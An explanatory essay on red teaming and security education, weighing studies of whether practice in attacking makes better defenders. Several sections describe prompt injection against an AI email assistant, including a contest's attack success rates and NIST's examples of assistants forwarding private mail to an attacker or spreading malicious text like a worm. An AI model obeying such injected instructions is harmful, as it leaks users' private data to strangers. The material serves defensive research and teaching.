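# Must good defenders think like attackers? Red teaming and the building of secure systems

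## What do red teams, blue teams and builders do?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The system may be a military plan, a company's network, a program or an AI model. The attackers form the red team, and some of them are now AI systems. The blue team runs the system's defences, detects attacks and responds to them. Builders design and write the system, usually long before either team sees it. A common saying in the field is that nobody can defend a system without thinking like an attacker. Some people go further and say that those who have broken systems build the best ones.

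The colours come from Kriegsspiel ("war game"), a tabletop game on which Prussian army officers trained in the early nineteenth century. According to The CyberWire, blue pieces stood for the Prussians, who mostly wore blue, and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, according to WTOP (2026), the US military assigned whole teams to play the enemy and expose weaknesses before a real opponent could. The US Army even fielded an opposing force that used Soviet tactics, and a former soldier recalled on The CyberWire that it "ran circles around us for two weeks". In 1971 the US Air Force paid for "tiger teams" to expose weaknesses in a computer system, Multics, in the same way.

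In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a *red team* has two tasks, which are to demonstrate what a successful attack would do and to demonstrate what works for the defenders. The second task is easy to forget, but if a red team reports only its break-ins, the blue team can't tell which of its alarms were useful.

### An assistant that reads email

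An AI assistant that reads a user's email and can send replies is a realistic example. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) notes that Microsoft issued a formal vulnerability notice in 2025 for an attack by email on its Copilot assistant.

The builder connects a language model to the mailbox, writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, and decides what the assistant may do on its own. For example, the builder decides whether it may write to any address or only to people the user already knows, and whether the user must approve each message. These choices, made before any attack, largely determine how much damage an attack could do.

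The blue team takes over once the assistant is running. Its members check records of what the assistant read, what it sent and to whom, looking for signs of trouble such as a burst of mail to an unfamiliar address. When they see one, they cut off the assistant's access and work out what happened. According to NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the blue team in a formal exercise defends over a significant period under rules that a neutral "White Team" referees.

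The red team plays a stranger who wants something from the mailbox. It writes emails containing orders meant for the model and checks whether the assistant obeys. NIST (2025), in a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, describes an email assistant that forwards private messages to the attacker, and another that mails the malicious text to everyone in the user's contact list, so that it spreads like a worm. Finding such problems and fixing them can be separate jobs. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the remedies. In a purple team, red and blue work together and share findings as they go, so the defenders can adjust an alarm soon after an attack gets past it.

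The red team's attack on the assistant was a prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that an AI model reads, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. It works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the email both as text, with no reliable mark to separate instructions from information. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, because its broader term also covers instructions that the user types.) A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what its developer forbids, such as a convincing fraudulent letter to a pensioner. The difference matters to a defender because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection.

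A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. The assistant's vulnerability is that it mixes orders and information. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, in this case a particular email that gets the private messages forwarded. One vulnerability can support thousands of exploits, so blocking a single email doesn't fix the flaw. NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers procedures and internal controls as well as code, so an alarm that nobody reads at weekends counts too.

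Judging any of this requires a threat model, a statement of what is protected, from whom, and what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. Abdelnabi and colleagues built a public contest around a simulated email assistant and described their threat model in unusual detail. The attacker could send one email and knew how the defences worked, but could not see the model's replies, its standing instructions or the exact name of the tool that sends mail. Changing just one of these assumptions may make a safe assistant very insecure. Because the organisers disclosed the defences, contestants could make adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target.

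### One flaw against all of them

A builder must rule out every exploitable flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Howard and LeBlanc's textbook *Writing Secure Code*, which University of Twente teaching slides quote, lists further disadvantages for the defender, who can prepare only against known attacks and must stay constantly vigilant and play by the rules.

Some arithmetic shows how steep the slope is. Suppose the email assistant has 40 flaws, each enough for a successful attack. A careful builder removes 95% of them, which is 38, and two remain. An attacker has a 30% chance of finding each of the two, and finding one has no bearing on finding the other. The attacker then misses both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and succeeds with probability

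1 − 0.7² = 0.51, or 51%.

So the builder removed 95% of the flaws and still loses slightly more often than not. Removing one more would reduce the risk to 30%, and only removing the last would reduce it to zero. The builder's work still helped a great deal, because the same attacker would have failed less than once in a million tries against all 40 flaws.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence. If the two flaws are of the same kind, any attacker who can find one will find both, and the risk falls to 30%. If they require such different skills that nobody who finds one ever finds the other, it rises to 60%. The assumption matters more when there are more attackers. The probability that at least one of three independent attackers gets in is 1 − 0.49³, about 88%, but real attackers share tools and read the same write-ups, so three may be little better than one.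 The two remaining flaws are also the ones the builder failed to see, rather than a random pair from the forty, so a tester with the builder's habits will probably overlook them too.

Defenders who layer protections face the same difficulty. Two filters that each miss one malicious email in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their misses are independent. NIST warns that AI systems used to detect harmful exchanges may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

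The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, worked through a larger case. Paddy, of the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian has to stop him. The software has a million bugs, each of which takes on average a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian has ten million hours of testing a year and finds thousands of bugs, but probably not Paddy's, because "different testers find different bugs". Anderson says Brian finds 100,000 bugs a year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson's own rates give 10,000 bugs and 1%, so he overstated the defender's chances, and his argument is stronger than he made it.

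Anderson also saw two remedies that don't require Brian to out-search Paddy for bugs. A single change, such as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run), might remove a large share of the dangerous bugs at once. Or the builder might make the part on which security depends small enough to check completely. For the email assistant, a rule in ordinary code that allows mail only to existing contacts would stop messages to strangers, however an attacker worded the injection.

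The saying that an attacker needs to find only one flaw is also quite misleading. Richard Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, reversed it for the blue team, which has to notice only one of an intruder's many traces to begin a response. Zeltser similarly notes that an attack runs through several stages, and interrupting any of them can stop it. The security engineer Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects that the saying makes anything short of perfection sound worthless.

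The email contest supports both sides. Contestants sent about 371,000 emails in its first phase, and about 3,000 of them, under 1%, reached the model, escaped detection, triggered the sending tool and got both the address and the contents right. That attack success rate per attempt looks reassuring, but the share of teams that succeeded was much higher. At the level where the assistant had to find a budget figure in another email and send it off, 60% of the teams that tried got past a text filter guarding GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 17% got past all the defences at once. These teams succeeded through persistence. Those that beat the text filter had failed 89 times on average beforehand, and those that beat a second language model acting as judge had failed 506 times.

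Contestants faced no penalty for failed attempts. Outside a contest, five hundred malicious emails would give a blue team five hundred chances to notice the attack. The emails that worked best on the model were also easier to catch. Those that the detectors flagged had triggered the sending tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for those that went unflagged. When the organisers strengthened the defences and ran a second, shorter phase, no contestant beat the full set of defences around GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this result which change was responsible.

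### How AI red teaming differs from penetration testing

In penetration testing, which is older than AI red teaming, authorised experts try to break into a computer system and report the flaws they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that these flaws are usually reproducible and explainable, and that their severity is straightforward to assess. Much of what an AI red team finds lacks all three properties. The same email may fool the assistant one day and fail the next, because the model's output is partly random, so a tester has to estimate how often an attack works. Nobody may be able to explain why the attack worked or predict which other wordings would work. When the reported flaw is that the assistant wrote something harmful, its severity is hard to assess because people disagree about what counts as harm.

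Microsoft's team also tests for failures that involve no attacker, by playing ordinary users who run into them by accident, including people in distress who turn to a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when it reaches such a user than when someone has worked to extract it. The practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) put similar weight on catching harmful content in advance, which isn't always necessary for other kinds of system.

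The boundary between red teaming and penetration testing is still unclear. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports a distinction by method, in which red teamers model an adversary and map a system's weaknesses from that adversary's point of view, while penetration testers look for holes. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls AI red teaming fuzzy and its relation to penetration testing unsettled. In daily work the two overlap. In one of the Microsoft team's case studies, an attacker could have used an AI video service to reach internal resources because a video-processing component was outdated, the sort of flaw a penetration tester would have looked for in any product.

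*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a more serious complaint, that AI companies mostly test what they have already built, whereas red teaming was originally meant to criticise a plan early enough to change it. A red team that tests the finished email assistant can report which malicious emails work, but at the design stage it could have asked why the assistant needs to send mail without approval.

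### Four claims in one slogan

People who say "think like an attacker" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

- **It is a useful habit of thought.** A builder who keeps asking how the email assistant could go wrong will design it better, even without ever attacking anything. The habit has a known failure, which a red-teaming glossary from the University at Albany (2019) calls mirror-imaging: assuming that the adversary shares one's own values, goals and way of deciding.
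- **Practice in attacking trains defenders.** Someone who has written malicious emails will be better at spotting or blocking them than someone who spent the same hours studying defence. The comparison with those other hours is essential, since almost any training beats none.
- **Attack is a necessary test.** However good the design looks, nobody should trust it until a capable person has tried to break it. The record of Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Red Team hacks all computer defenses* is the kind of evidence that counts here. Over two years the American laboratory's red team, at its customers' invitation, broke into or devised successful mock attacks on 35 information systems out of 35.
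- **People who have attacked make better builders.** This is a claim about careers, and a perfect score at breaking systems does little to support it. The Sandia team might have built 35 better systems, or 35 with different holes.

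## What does it mean to think like an attacker?

Most accounts of attacker thinking start from *The Security Mindset*, a short essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008). Schneier recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address, and the company then posted a tube of live ants. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address anyone wrote down.

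Schneier's other examples work the same way. Owners paint SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier, on their valuables to prove ownership. His first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police. A student on a security course at the University of Washington noticed that a car dealership had returned her car after a service when she gave only her surname. Each arrangement works well for honest people but relies on an assumption nobody checks, such as that the person who knows the surname owns the car.

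Schneier contrasted engineering, which he saw as making things work, with the security mindset, which involves thinking about how someone could make them fail. He thought good security professionals think this way involuntarily and can't enter a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. He also guessed that the habit is much harder to teach than technical knowledge, and educators have since begun to test this on students.

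Several readers objected in the comments under the essay that good engineers study failure too. One of them, Pat Cahalan, gave probably the best answer. Most engineers consider failures that nobody intends, such as floods or lightning strikes, whereas security people consider failures that somebody causes deliberately. A fault that an ordinary user would trigger once in a million sessions will occur in the first session of an attacker who knows about it. But Cahalan conceded that natural failures are often far more common than malicious ones, so in practice it may be better to listen to the engineer.

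Another reader asked what separates the security mindset from a criminal one. Schneier replied that the similarities are "pretty deep and essential", and that the difference is whether a person uses the insight to fix the weakness or profit from it.

### What security professionals say about it

Schneier was describing himself and people he knew. In *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having the mindset, and looked for recurring themes in the interviews. The researchers concluded that the mindset has three connected aspects: monitoring for anomalies, investigating an anomaly to see whether it reveals a security flaw, and evaluating how much the flaw matters in its wider setting.

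In the earlier email assistant example, someone monitoring the assistant notices that its reply to a customer contains an odd sentence that also appears in a stranger's email. They investigate by finding out whether strangers can steer the assistant by writing to it. They evaluate the problem by asking what a stranger would gain, which depends on what the assistant can read and whom it can write to.

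Schneier's essay covers only the first two. He wrote that the important thing was to notice the dealership's security and then question it, and he set aside the dealer's liability and insurance as "domain expertise". The professionals in the interviews counted that kind of judgement as part of the mindset. A tester who reports every flaw with equal alarm therefore has the mindset on Schneier's account, but only part of it on theirs.

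Schoenmakers and colleagues say the three aspects also develop in different ways and have different consequences for the people who have them. This is a first hint that the mindset may not be a single thing.

Participants mostly spoke well of it, but they also described damage to their mental health, friction at work and strain in their personal relationships. Twenty-one interviews can't show how common these problems are. Monitoring seems the likeliest source, because a habit that runs involuntarily doesn't stop at the end of the working day. Readers of Schneier's essay described something similar. One said that his analysis of a weakness sometimes drew the response that only a criminal would think like that, when he had expected people to be annoyed by the weakness. Another thought that considering every threat at every moment would make life unbearable. (The distress that some AI red teamers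 report has a different source, the material they have to read and write.)

### One attitude or several?

The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* calls adversarial thinking "the fundamental skill of cybersecurity". Padmos, in *Against Mindset* (2018), doubts that such a single skill exists. He argues that the field has accepted, with little evidence, that one attitude lets people think like an attacker. He proposes several security-relevant attitudes instead, each tied to a role in developing a system. On this view, the person who decides what the email assistant may do needs a different attitude from the person who watches its logs, and a course should train them differently.

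The later interview study doesn't refute Padmos. Its participants selected themselves, and all of them already believed that they had a security mindset. The interviews therefore show what such people mean by the term, but not whether good defenders have more of it than poor ones, or whether many accountants and bridge engineers think the same way without having a name for it. To answer Padmos, someone would have to measure monitoring, investigating and evaluating in a mixed group of people, and check whether the three are correlated and whether they predict success at security work. If the three were unrelated, his several attitudes would describe the facts better than a single mindset.

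In *Mr Hyde Or Dr. Jekyll?*, an earlier survey with a much larger sample, Pumphrey (2014) looked for types of security professional. He asked 330 professionals six questions about their work preferences and used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of answers. He found six classes. The largest, which he called "General Protectors", held 173 people, or about 52%, and he took its size as a sign that security departments are full of people who think alike.

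His own figures make that hard to accept. The General Protectors agreed unanimously on only one question, that losing reputation or confidentiality harms an organisation more than losing an asset. On each of the other five, between a quarter and two fifths of them differed from the majority. They look more like the people left over after the distinctive groups were removed. The number of classes is also uncertain. A standard criterion favoured two, but Pumphrey preferred six because two classes separated people poorly and a different test supported six.

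Pumphrey developed the questions by writing to 82 chapter presidents of a security association to ask what would identify an effective security worker. He received eight usable responses, and many of the experts seem to have thought he wanted questions for job interviews. The final six questions asked, for example, whether people preferred technical projects to planning and whether they waited for alerts or looked for problems themselves, but none tested whether anyone could find a flaw.

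When Pumphrey asked people to name the biggest threat to their network, most in every class chose an accident or carelessness over a malicious act. Three of the four possible answers were non-malicious, which will have tilted the result, but it hardly suggests a profession preoccupied with attackers. Pumphrey also tested whether traits that researchers associate with hackers predicted a person's class. Deceptiveness overlapped too much with the other traits for him to isolate its effect, and his scale for distrust was unreliable, so the survey doesn't establish whether security work attracts suspicious people.

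### Three abilities

In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) found "think like a hacker" too vague to build a syllabus on, so they borrowed the psychologist Robert Sternberg's division of intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts. In hackers, they matched these to technical capability, an unconventional perspective and strategic reasoning.

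Their best illustration is an intruder whom the astronomer Clifford Stoll tracked in the 1980s. The intruder had the technical skill of a professional Unix administrator. The intruder was also creative, noticing that a text editor's mail feature, meant for moving files between users, could also put a file among the operating system's own files, which gave the intruder full control. The editor's developers had probably never considered this, because nobody has a legitimate reason to send mail there. The intruder showed strategy by altering the logs and leaving hidden ways back in.

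Hamman and Hopkinson argue that a hacker needs technical ability to begin, creativity to avoid depending on other people's discoveries, and strategy to avoid getting caught. A defender can use the same abilities to recognise an intruder's traces, find flaws first and predict the next move. The computer scientist Fred Schneider, whom they quote, compares adversarial thinking to game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Creativity matters so much in security, he explains, because game theory specifies every player's possible moves in advance, while working out what moves are possible is a large part of a security expert's job.

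This division is more useful than the slogan because a teacher can set a separate exercise for each ability. It is still a proposal, which Hamman and Hopkinson based on one theory of intelligence among many and on famous hackers, without measuring any of the three abilities in those hackers. They also admit that nobody yet knew whether the popular creative exercises develop the ability or only reveal who has it. Their division is at least compatible with Padmos's view, since they expect the same student to be strong in one ability and weak in another.

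### Imagining attacks and removing assumptions

All of these accounts concern people who find flaws, but building a system without flaws may take a different kind of thinking.

Ed Felten, of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, came close to this point in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply to Schneier. A harmless failure is an odd result that an outsider can cause but that seems to hurt nobody, such as ants arriving at a stranger's house. Felten's example was companies that sent email from invented addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Someone registered the domain and received the replies and undeliverable messages, some of which contained private information. A clever designer might have foreseen this, but one who refused to tolerate harmless failures would have been safe without needing to foresee it.

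Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the distinction explicit in two 2017 posts. As LessWrong's *security mindset* page summarises them, spotting many flaws is not enough to build a secure system. Yudkowsky called the lesser skill "ordinary paranoia", in which the builder imagines an attack, blocks it, and moves on to the next. The deeper skill is making the system's security depend on a few assumptions that people can check.

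Password storage shows the difference. An ordinarily paranoid builder imagines a thief copying the file of passwords, and so hides or encrypts it. The passwords are then safe only while the hiding place or the key stays secret. A builder with the deeper mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the system can check against what a user types but which can't easily be turned back into the password. The builder no longer has to assume that nobody will steal the file, although a thief who does could still guess weak passwords.

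The more assumptions a system's security depends on, the more likely at least one is false. Suppose a system is secure only if ten assumptions all hold, and each has a 95% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With three assumptions, it is 0.95³, or about 86%. In the same total time, a builder with three assumptions can also spend more than three times as long checking each one.

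For the email assistant, ordinary paranoia produces a longer and longer list of suspicious phrases to filter. The rule that allows mail only to existing contacts belongs to the deeper kind. It still has assumptions of its own, for instance that an attacker can't get into the contact list, but a builder can write them down. Designing such a rule takes some idea of what an attacker wants, and much less skill at writing malicious emails. This is awkward for the claim that people who break systems make the best builders. (Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, goes further and objects to asking ordinary developers to think like attackers at all.)

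### Does the mindset suit machine learning?

Yudkowsky wanted AI developers to adopt the deeper mindset when they try to make powerful systems pursue the goals that people intend. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in 2023 that intuitions from computer security fit machine learning poorly. He argued that security is unusual because an intelligent opponent is searching for any flaw. A well-trained AI system shouldn't hunt for loopholes in its own instructions, so in his view developers should aim to avoid creating an adversary rather than to defend against one. He added that trained models tolerate many changes that would break an ordinary program.

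A security engineer can answer that tolerating random damage is weak evidence that a system will tolerate damage someone chooses. In the email contest, for example, the assistant withstood almost every individual email but still lost to teams that kept trying. Models that read strangers' email already have human opponents, however well their developers trained them.

Pope's argument is stronger when it concerns the model's own behaviour, because there the two sides disagree about whether an opponent exists. A habit of suspicion can't settle that question, so developers have to test what their training methods produce. Even so, engineers who assume good behaviour have no second line of defence if they are wrong, while wrongly assuming hostility mostly wastes effort and makes the system less useful.

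## Does learning to attack make people better defenders?

The question matters to universities because the time students spend breaking into systems is taken from learning to secure them. To answer it, a researcher has to give one group practice in attacking and another the same amount of practice in defending, then measure how well both groups defend. Few people have tried this, and most of the evidence comes from classes and contests in which the same people both attacked and defended.

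### A randomised comparison

Mink and Freiling, at the University of Mannheim, raised the question in *Is Attack Better Than Defense?* (2006), and Mink then tested it for his doctorate. His thesis, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (2009), compares ways to teach IT security and describes two three-day courses that he and his colleagues ran in Aachen in March 2007. More than 100 people applied and about 40 took part. Mink used a knowledge test to divide them into those who knew a lot about security and those who knew little, then randomly assigned the members of each group to the two courses. Without random assignment, the keenest or most able students might all have chosen the attack course.

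Both courses had the same lectures, on subjects such as network security and malware, but different exercises. In the malware session, for example, the attack group installed and analysed a Trojan horse, while the defence group searched for hidden malware and set up a tool that detects altered files.

All the students took the same final test, which tested defence. Each student took over as administrator of a company computer in which Mink had planted 12 security holes and configuration errors. The student had to find and fix these, then complete three configuration tasks, for a maximum of 15 points. Mink also repeated the knowledge test and gave a questionnaire on attitudes to security.

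| Measure | Attack course | Defence course |
|---|---|---|
| Practical test, all students (out of 15) | 6.11 | 5.70 |
| Practical test, little prior knowledge | 5.41 | 5.45 |
| Practical test, much prior knowledge | 6.82 | 5.96 |
| Knowledge test, before and after (out of 41) | 19.6, then 28.2 | 19.9, then 25.5 |
| Attitudes, before and after (from −12 to 24) | 12.2, then 14.7 | 13.6, then 15.4 |

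(The last two rows average Mink's figures for students with little and much prior knowledge.)

The attack group scored 0.41 points higher on the practical test (p = 0.529). If the two courses were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The attack course seemed to help students who already knew a lot and to make no difference to the others, but that pattern could easily be chance too (p = 0.489).

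This doesn't show that the courses were equally good. Mink's confidence intervals imply that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 points in favour of defence to 1.7 points in favour of attack. With about 20 students in each course, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of nearly two points or more, about a third of the defence group's score. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.41 points would have required about 430 students in each course.

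The knowledge test is better evidence for the attack course. Students on that course improved their scores by 43.85%, compared with 27.88% for the defence course. Mink tested only the practical exam for statistical significance, but a rough calculation from his published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the gap in final knowledge scores. I would still be cautious, partly because a study with several outcomes is more likely to produce one such result by chance. Some of the test's questions were also about attackers' tools, including which program someone could use for a denial-of-service attack (one that overwhelms a system so that its users can't reach it). And the students who had learned more found hardly any more of the planted holes.

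Mink reported that the attack group's attitudes improved 45.7% more than the defence group's. But the attack group started lower and still finished slightly lower, so this is weak evidence that its students came to care more about security. When searching the computer, attack students tended to look for malware first, while defence students checked sooner for weak passwords and unnecessary network services. Mink suspected that the attack students had a better sense of the real dangers, but weak passwords are also a real danger.

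Some flaws in the experiment favoured the attack course. The defence course ran first, and computer crashes delayed its lectures and shortened its exercises. When the attack course ran a week later, the same lecturers had fixed most of the faults and spoke more fluently. They also knew the study's hypothesis.

Another flaw was that both groups did the same work in two sessions, which probably hid any difference between them. Mink couldn't devise a good attack exercise for the session on firewalls or a good defence exercise for the one on web applications. He found the two approaches hard to separate in general, because administrators use many "hacker tools" to check their own systems. A good defence course therefore already includes some attacking, which makes the slogan harder to test and perhaps less controversial than it sounds.

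Mink concluded that his data neither confirmed nor refuted the advantage of attack training. He still favoured including it, based on his teaching experience, and recommended combining the two approaches. Security Journey, a training company, was less careful. Its page *Why an Offensive Approach to Security Training Is Effective* cites research from Mannheim as showing that developers who learn attack methods become better defenders, although the researchers claimed only a tendency.

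### The case for starting with attack

*Why You Should Start with the Offense* (Kranch, 2019) makes the fullest argument for teaching attack first. Kranch, who taught at the US Army's academy at West Point, wrote that no earlier research had compared the two kinds of teaching, apparently unaware of Mink's thesis. He compared them by reviewing teaching materials rather than running an experiment. He took 135 core concepts from three lists of what security students should know and set aside 19 that don't depend on the teaching method, such as communication skills. He then judged from textbooks, syllabuses and course materials which approach covers each of the remaining 116.

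He counts 103 of the concepts (89%) in attack teaching and 110 (95%) in defence teaching, with 97 in both. He infers that the two teach essentially the same core material, and that the choice between them should depend on what else they do for students.

His exceptions matter more than the totals suggest. The 13 concepts that only defence teaching covers include devising a defence, identifying a system's security goals, designing secure protocols and recovering from a break-in. The six that only attack teaching covers are mostly ways of devising or carrying out attacks. So on Kranch's own classification, a student who learned only to attack would miss several things that a defender or builder most needs to know.

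Kranch also argues that attack exercises motivate students better than defensive ones. Students in defensive competitions often face professional red teams, lose badly after months of preparation, and get little credit for the attacks they stop. Attack exercises can start easy and get harder, so students fail often, eventually succeed, and want to continue. In a 2017 contest he describes, the best teams patched their systems before his undergraduates could exploit them, but the students still broke into some of the weaker teams' systems and saw that as a victory.

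This is plausible, and motivation matters in a field where people have to keep learning. But a defence course could also set easier opponents and reward partial success, so the problem may be how teachers run defensive exercises. Kranch also claims that only attack teaching develops the security mindset, without measuring the mindset in anyone. (Whether it is responsible to teach these skills widely is a separate, ethical question.)

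### Students who defended before they attacked

*Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, 2015) analysed an assignment from an introductory security course at New York University. First, 75 students each wrote a monitor, a small program that lets a user read, overwrite or add to a file only with the right permission. Sixty-one of the monitors worked. The students then received copies of one another's monitors and wrote programs to get around them. Sixty-eight students produced a total of 325 valid attack programs.

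The researchers ran all 325 attacks against all 61 monitors, for a total of 19,825 trials. They scored each student's attacking by the share of monitors that at least one of the student's attacks defeated, and these scores ranged from 23% to 92%. They scored each monitor by the share of the 68 attackers who failed to defeat it.

The most effective attacks exploited an assumption built into many monitors. Some students had assumed, for example, that a user would open only one file at a time, so a single program that opened several files defeated many monitors. Most students got nearly all of their score from one such program, even if they submitted five or six.

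Hooshangi and colleagues found that students who wrote good monitors also wrote good attacks, but good attackers did not necessarily write good monitors. They suggested that students may benefit more from teaching that emphasises defence than from teaching that emphasises attack, though they noted that they hadn't proved causation.

The one-way finding makes sense as a description of the researchers' scatter plot of the two scores. Nearly all the good defenders were good attackers, but the good attackers included both good and bad defenders. The researchers gave no correlation between the scores, and one could not have shown this difference because a correlation is the same in both directions.

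They also noticed that students who could defeat their own monitors had usually written poor ones. This is partly inevitable, because a poor monitor is easier for anyone to defeat, including its author. But it also illustrates the gap between attacking and defending. These students could exploit a flaw in their own program that they had failed to prevent, perhaps because they had since seen how their classmates solved the same problem.

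### Build It, Break It, Fix It

The largest body of evidence comes from three contests in 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in total. Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2020), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, set out to test whether people could build secure software, because existing security contests mostly rewarded breaking it. Most contestants had just finished a series of four online security courses and averaged about ten years of programming experience. The second and third contests also included university students with less experience.

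Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. In the first phase, teams built a program to a published specification. One contest required a tamper-proof log of visitors to an art gallery, another a cash machine and a bank that communicate over a network an attacker controls, and the third a database that several users share under different permissions. To qualify, a program had to pass a set of correctness tests, and teams earned extra points for speed and optional features.

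In the second phase, teams received the source code of the qualifying programs and looked for bugs. They had to prove each bug with a test case, which the organisers' software checked automatically, usually against a reference version of the program. In the third phase, builders could fix their programs and recover points by showing that several reports concerned the same flaw.

The scoring gave weight to both security and correctness. If a required correctness test was worth 50 points, the builder lost 25 for an ordinary bug, 50 for a crash from a memory error, and 100 for a security exploit. The breaking team gained the same number of points, but teams that found the same bug split them, which encouraged teams to look for flaws that others would miss.

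Parker and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary teams. At the end of the building phase, Team 1 has 300 points and the fastest program. Team 2 has 315 points and a slightly slower program with an extra feature. Breakers then find a security flaw in Team 1's program and an ordinary bug in Team 2's. Team 1 falls to 200 points and Team 2 only to 290. The two teams that found Team 1's flaw get 50 points each.

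#### What made programs secure

The clearest result Parker and colleagues report is that programs in statically typed safe languages, such as Java and Go, were 11 times less likely than C or C++ programs to have a security flaw that another team found. C and C++ are fast, but they let a program read or overwrite memory that it shouldn't touch. The safe languages prevent most such errors, and they check before a program runs that each operation receives the right kind of data.

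The figure of 11 is a ratio of odds, and the corresponding change in probability is smaller. Breakers found security flaws in 17 of the 21 C and C++ programs, or 81%, so the odds of a flaw were 17 to 4. Dividing those odds by 11 gives a probability of about 28%, so the safer language would make a flaw in a typical program about a third as likely. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 2 to 50.

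Teams chose their own languages, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who choose C. But there is direct evidence that the language itself mattered, because seven C and C++ programs had crashes caused by memory errors and no program in any other language did. A builder who avoids C and C++ gets this protection without any practice in attacking. Before the breaking began, however, C and C++ teams scored about 113 points more than teams using statically typed languages, mostly for speed. That lead was slightly larger than the number of points a team lost for one security exploit.

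The successful teams also used established cryptographic libraries that left few choices to get wrong, and they kept the security-critical code small. In the database contest, the best programs checked permissions in a single function instead of repeating the check in every command. These habits are examples of the deeper mindset that Yudkowsky described.

Security courses seem to have helped less than one might hope. The factors kept in the final statistical model of which programs had security flaws did not include whether a team came from the online courses. In *Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make* (2020), Votipka and colleagues examined the contestants' mistakes more closely, using 94 programs and 866 exploits that teams submitted against them. Misunderstandings of a security concept caused flaws in 78% of the programs, while simple slips appeared in only 21%. A programmer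 might know that messages need encryption but not that an attacker could record an encrypted deposit and send it again. Either practice in attacking or a good explanation with an example might teach this.

#### What made teams good at breaking

Of the 141 teams that took part in the breaking phase, 115 had also built a qualifying program. After allowing for team size and for differences between the contests, Parker and colleagues estimate that these teams found about four more security bugs than the others (p = 0.045). They think this is intuitive, because a team that has just built a cash machine knows where another team's is likely to go wrong.

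The result only just reaches statistical significance, and its confidence interval runs from almost no extra bugs to about eight. The researchers also chose their model by trying every combination of the factors, which tends to make the remaining results look stronger than they are. The builders' advantage in total breaking score, which included ordinary bugs, was not significant (p = 0.119).

### Which way does the skill transfer?

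Both the New York assignment and the contests link skill at building with skill at attacking. In both, participants built first and attacked afterwards, and none then built something new, so neither tested the slogan's claim that attacking prepares people to defend. If either result shows one skill improving the other, it shows that building improves attacking.

Even that conclusion is doubtful, because the teams that built successfully were not a random sample. Only 26 of the breaking teams lacked a qualifying program, and 18 of those had tried to build one and failed. The other eight never seriously tried. The comparison is therefore mostly between teams that could produce a working program in two weeks and teams that couldn't. The successful teams might have found just as many extra bugs without a building phase.

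General ability could also produce the one-way pattern in New York. Suppose a class has 15 strong programmers, 30 average ones and 15 weak ones. The strong programmers defend and attack well. The average ones attack well but defend badly, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to remove them all. The weak ones do both badly. In this class, all 15 good defenders are good attackers, but only a third of the 45 good attackers are good defenders. Hooshangi and colleagues described this pattern, and here it appears even though neither skill has improved the other.

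Some successful security professionals started out by breaking into things. They may defend well because of what attacking taught them, or because curious and able people tend to become good at both attack and defense.

None of these studies followed people for long, either. Mink gave his practical test at the end of a three-day course, the New York students had a week for each part of their assignment, and each contest lasted about six weeks. When Mink repeated his courses in 2008, he sent the students another questionnaire a few weeks later, but he had not finished analysing the results when he submitted his thesis. A few weeks would be too short anyway to test Kranch's best argument, that attack training keeps people learning for years, or to show whether knowledge of particular attacks goes out of date faster than principles of sound design.

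The current evidence slightly favours teaching students to build something secure and then having them attack one another's work. This order has worked in practice, exposes students to mistakes they have just had the chance to make, and covers the defensive skills that Kranch found missing from attack teaching. There is no good evidence that a course made up mainly of attacking would produce better defenders.

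### An experiment that would settle it

The contests already provide most of what a better experiment needs. Their software is public and checks most bug reports automatically, and one full-time organiser and two part-time judges were enough to run the first contest. The main change would be to assign attack practice at random and then have everyone build a system.

Researchers could recruit programmers, measure their ability, and randomly assign them to three groups with the same hours of training. One group would attack existing programs, another would build and strengthen programs, and the third would split its time equally between the two. The courses would run at the same time, with the same lectures, so that no group suffered from early technical faults as Mink's defence students did.

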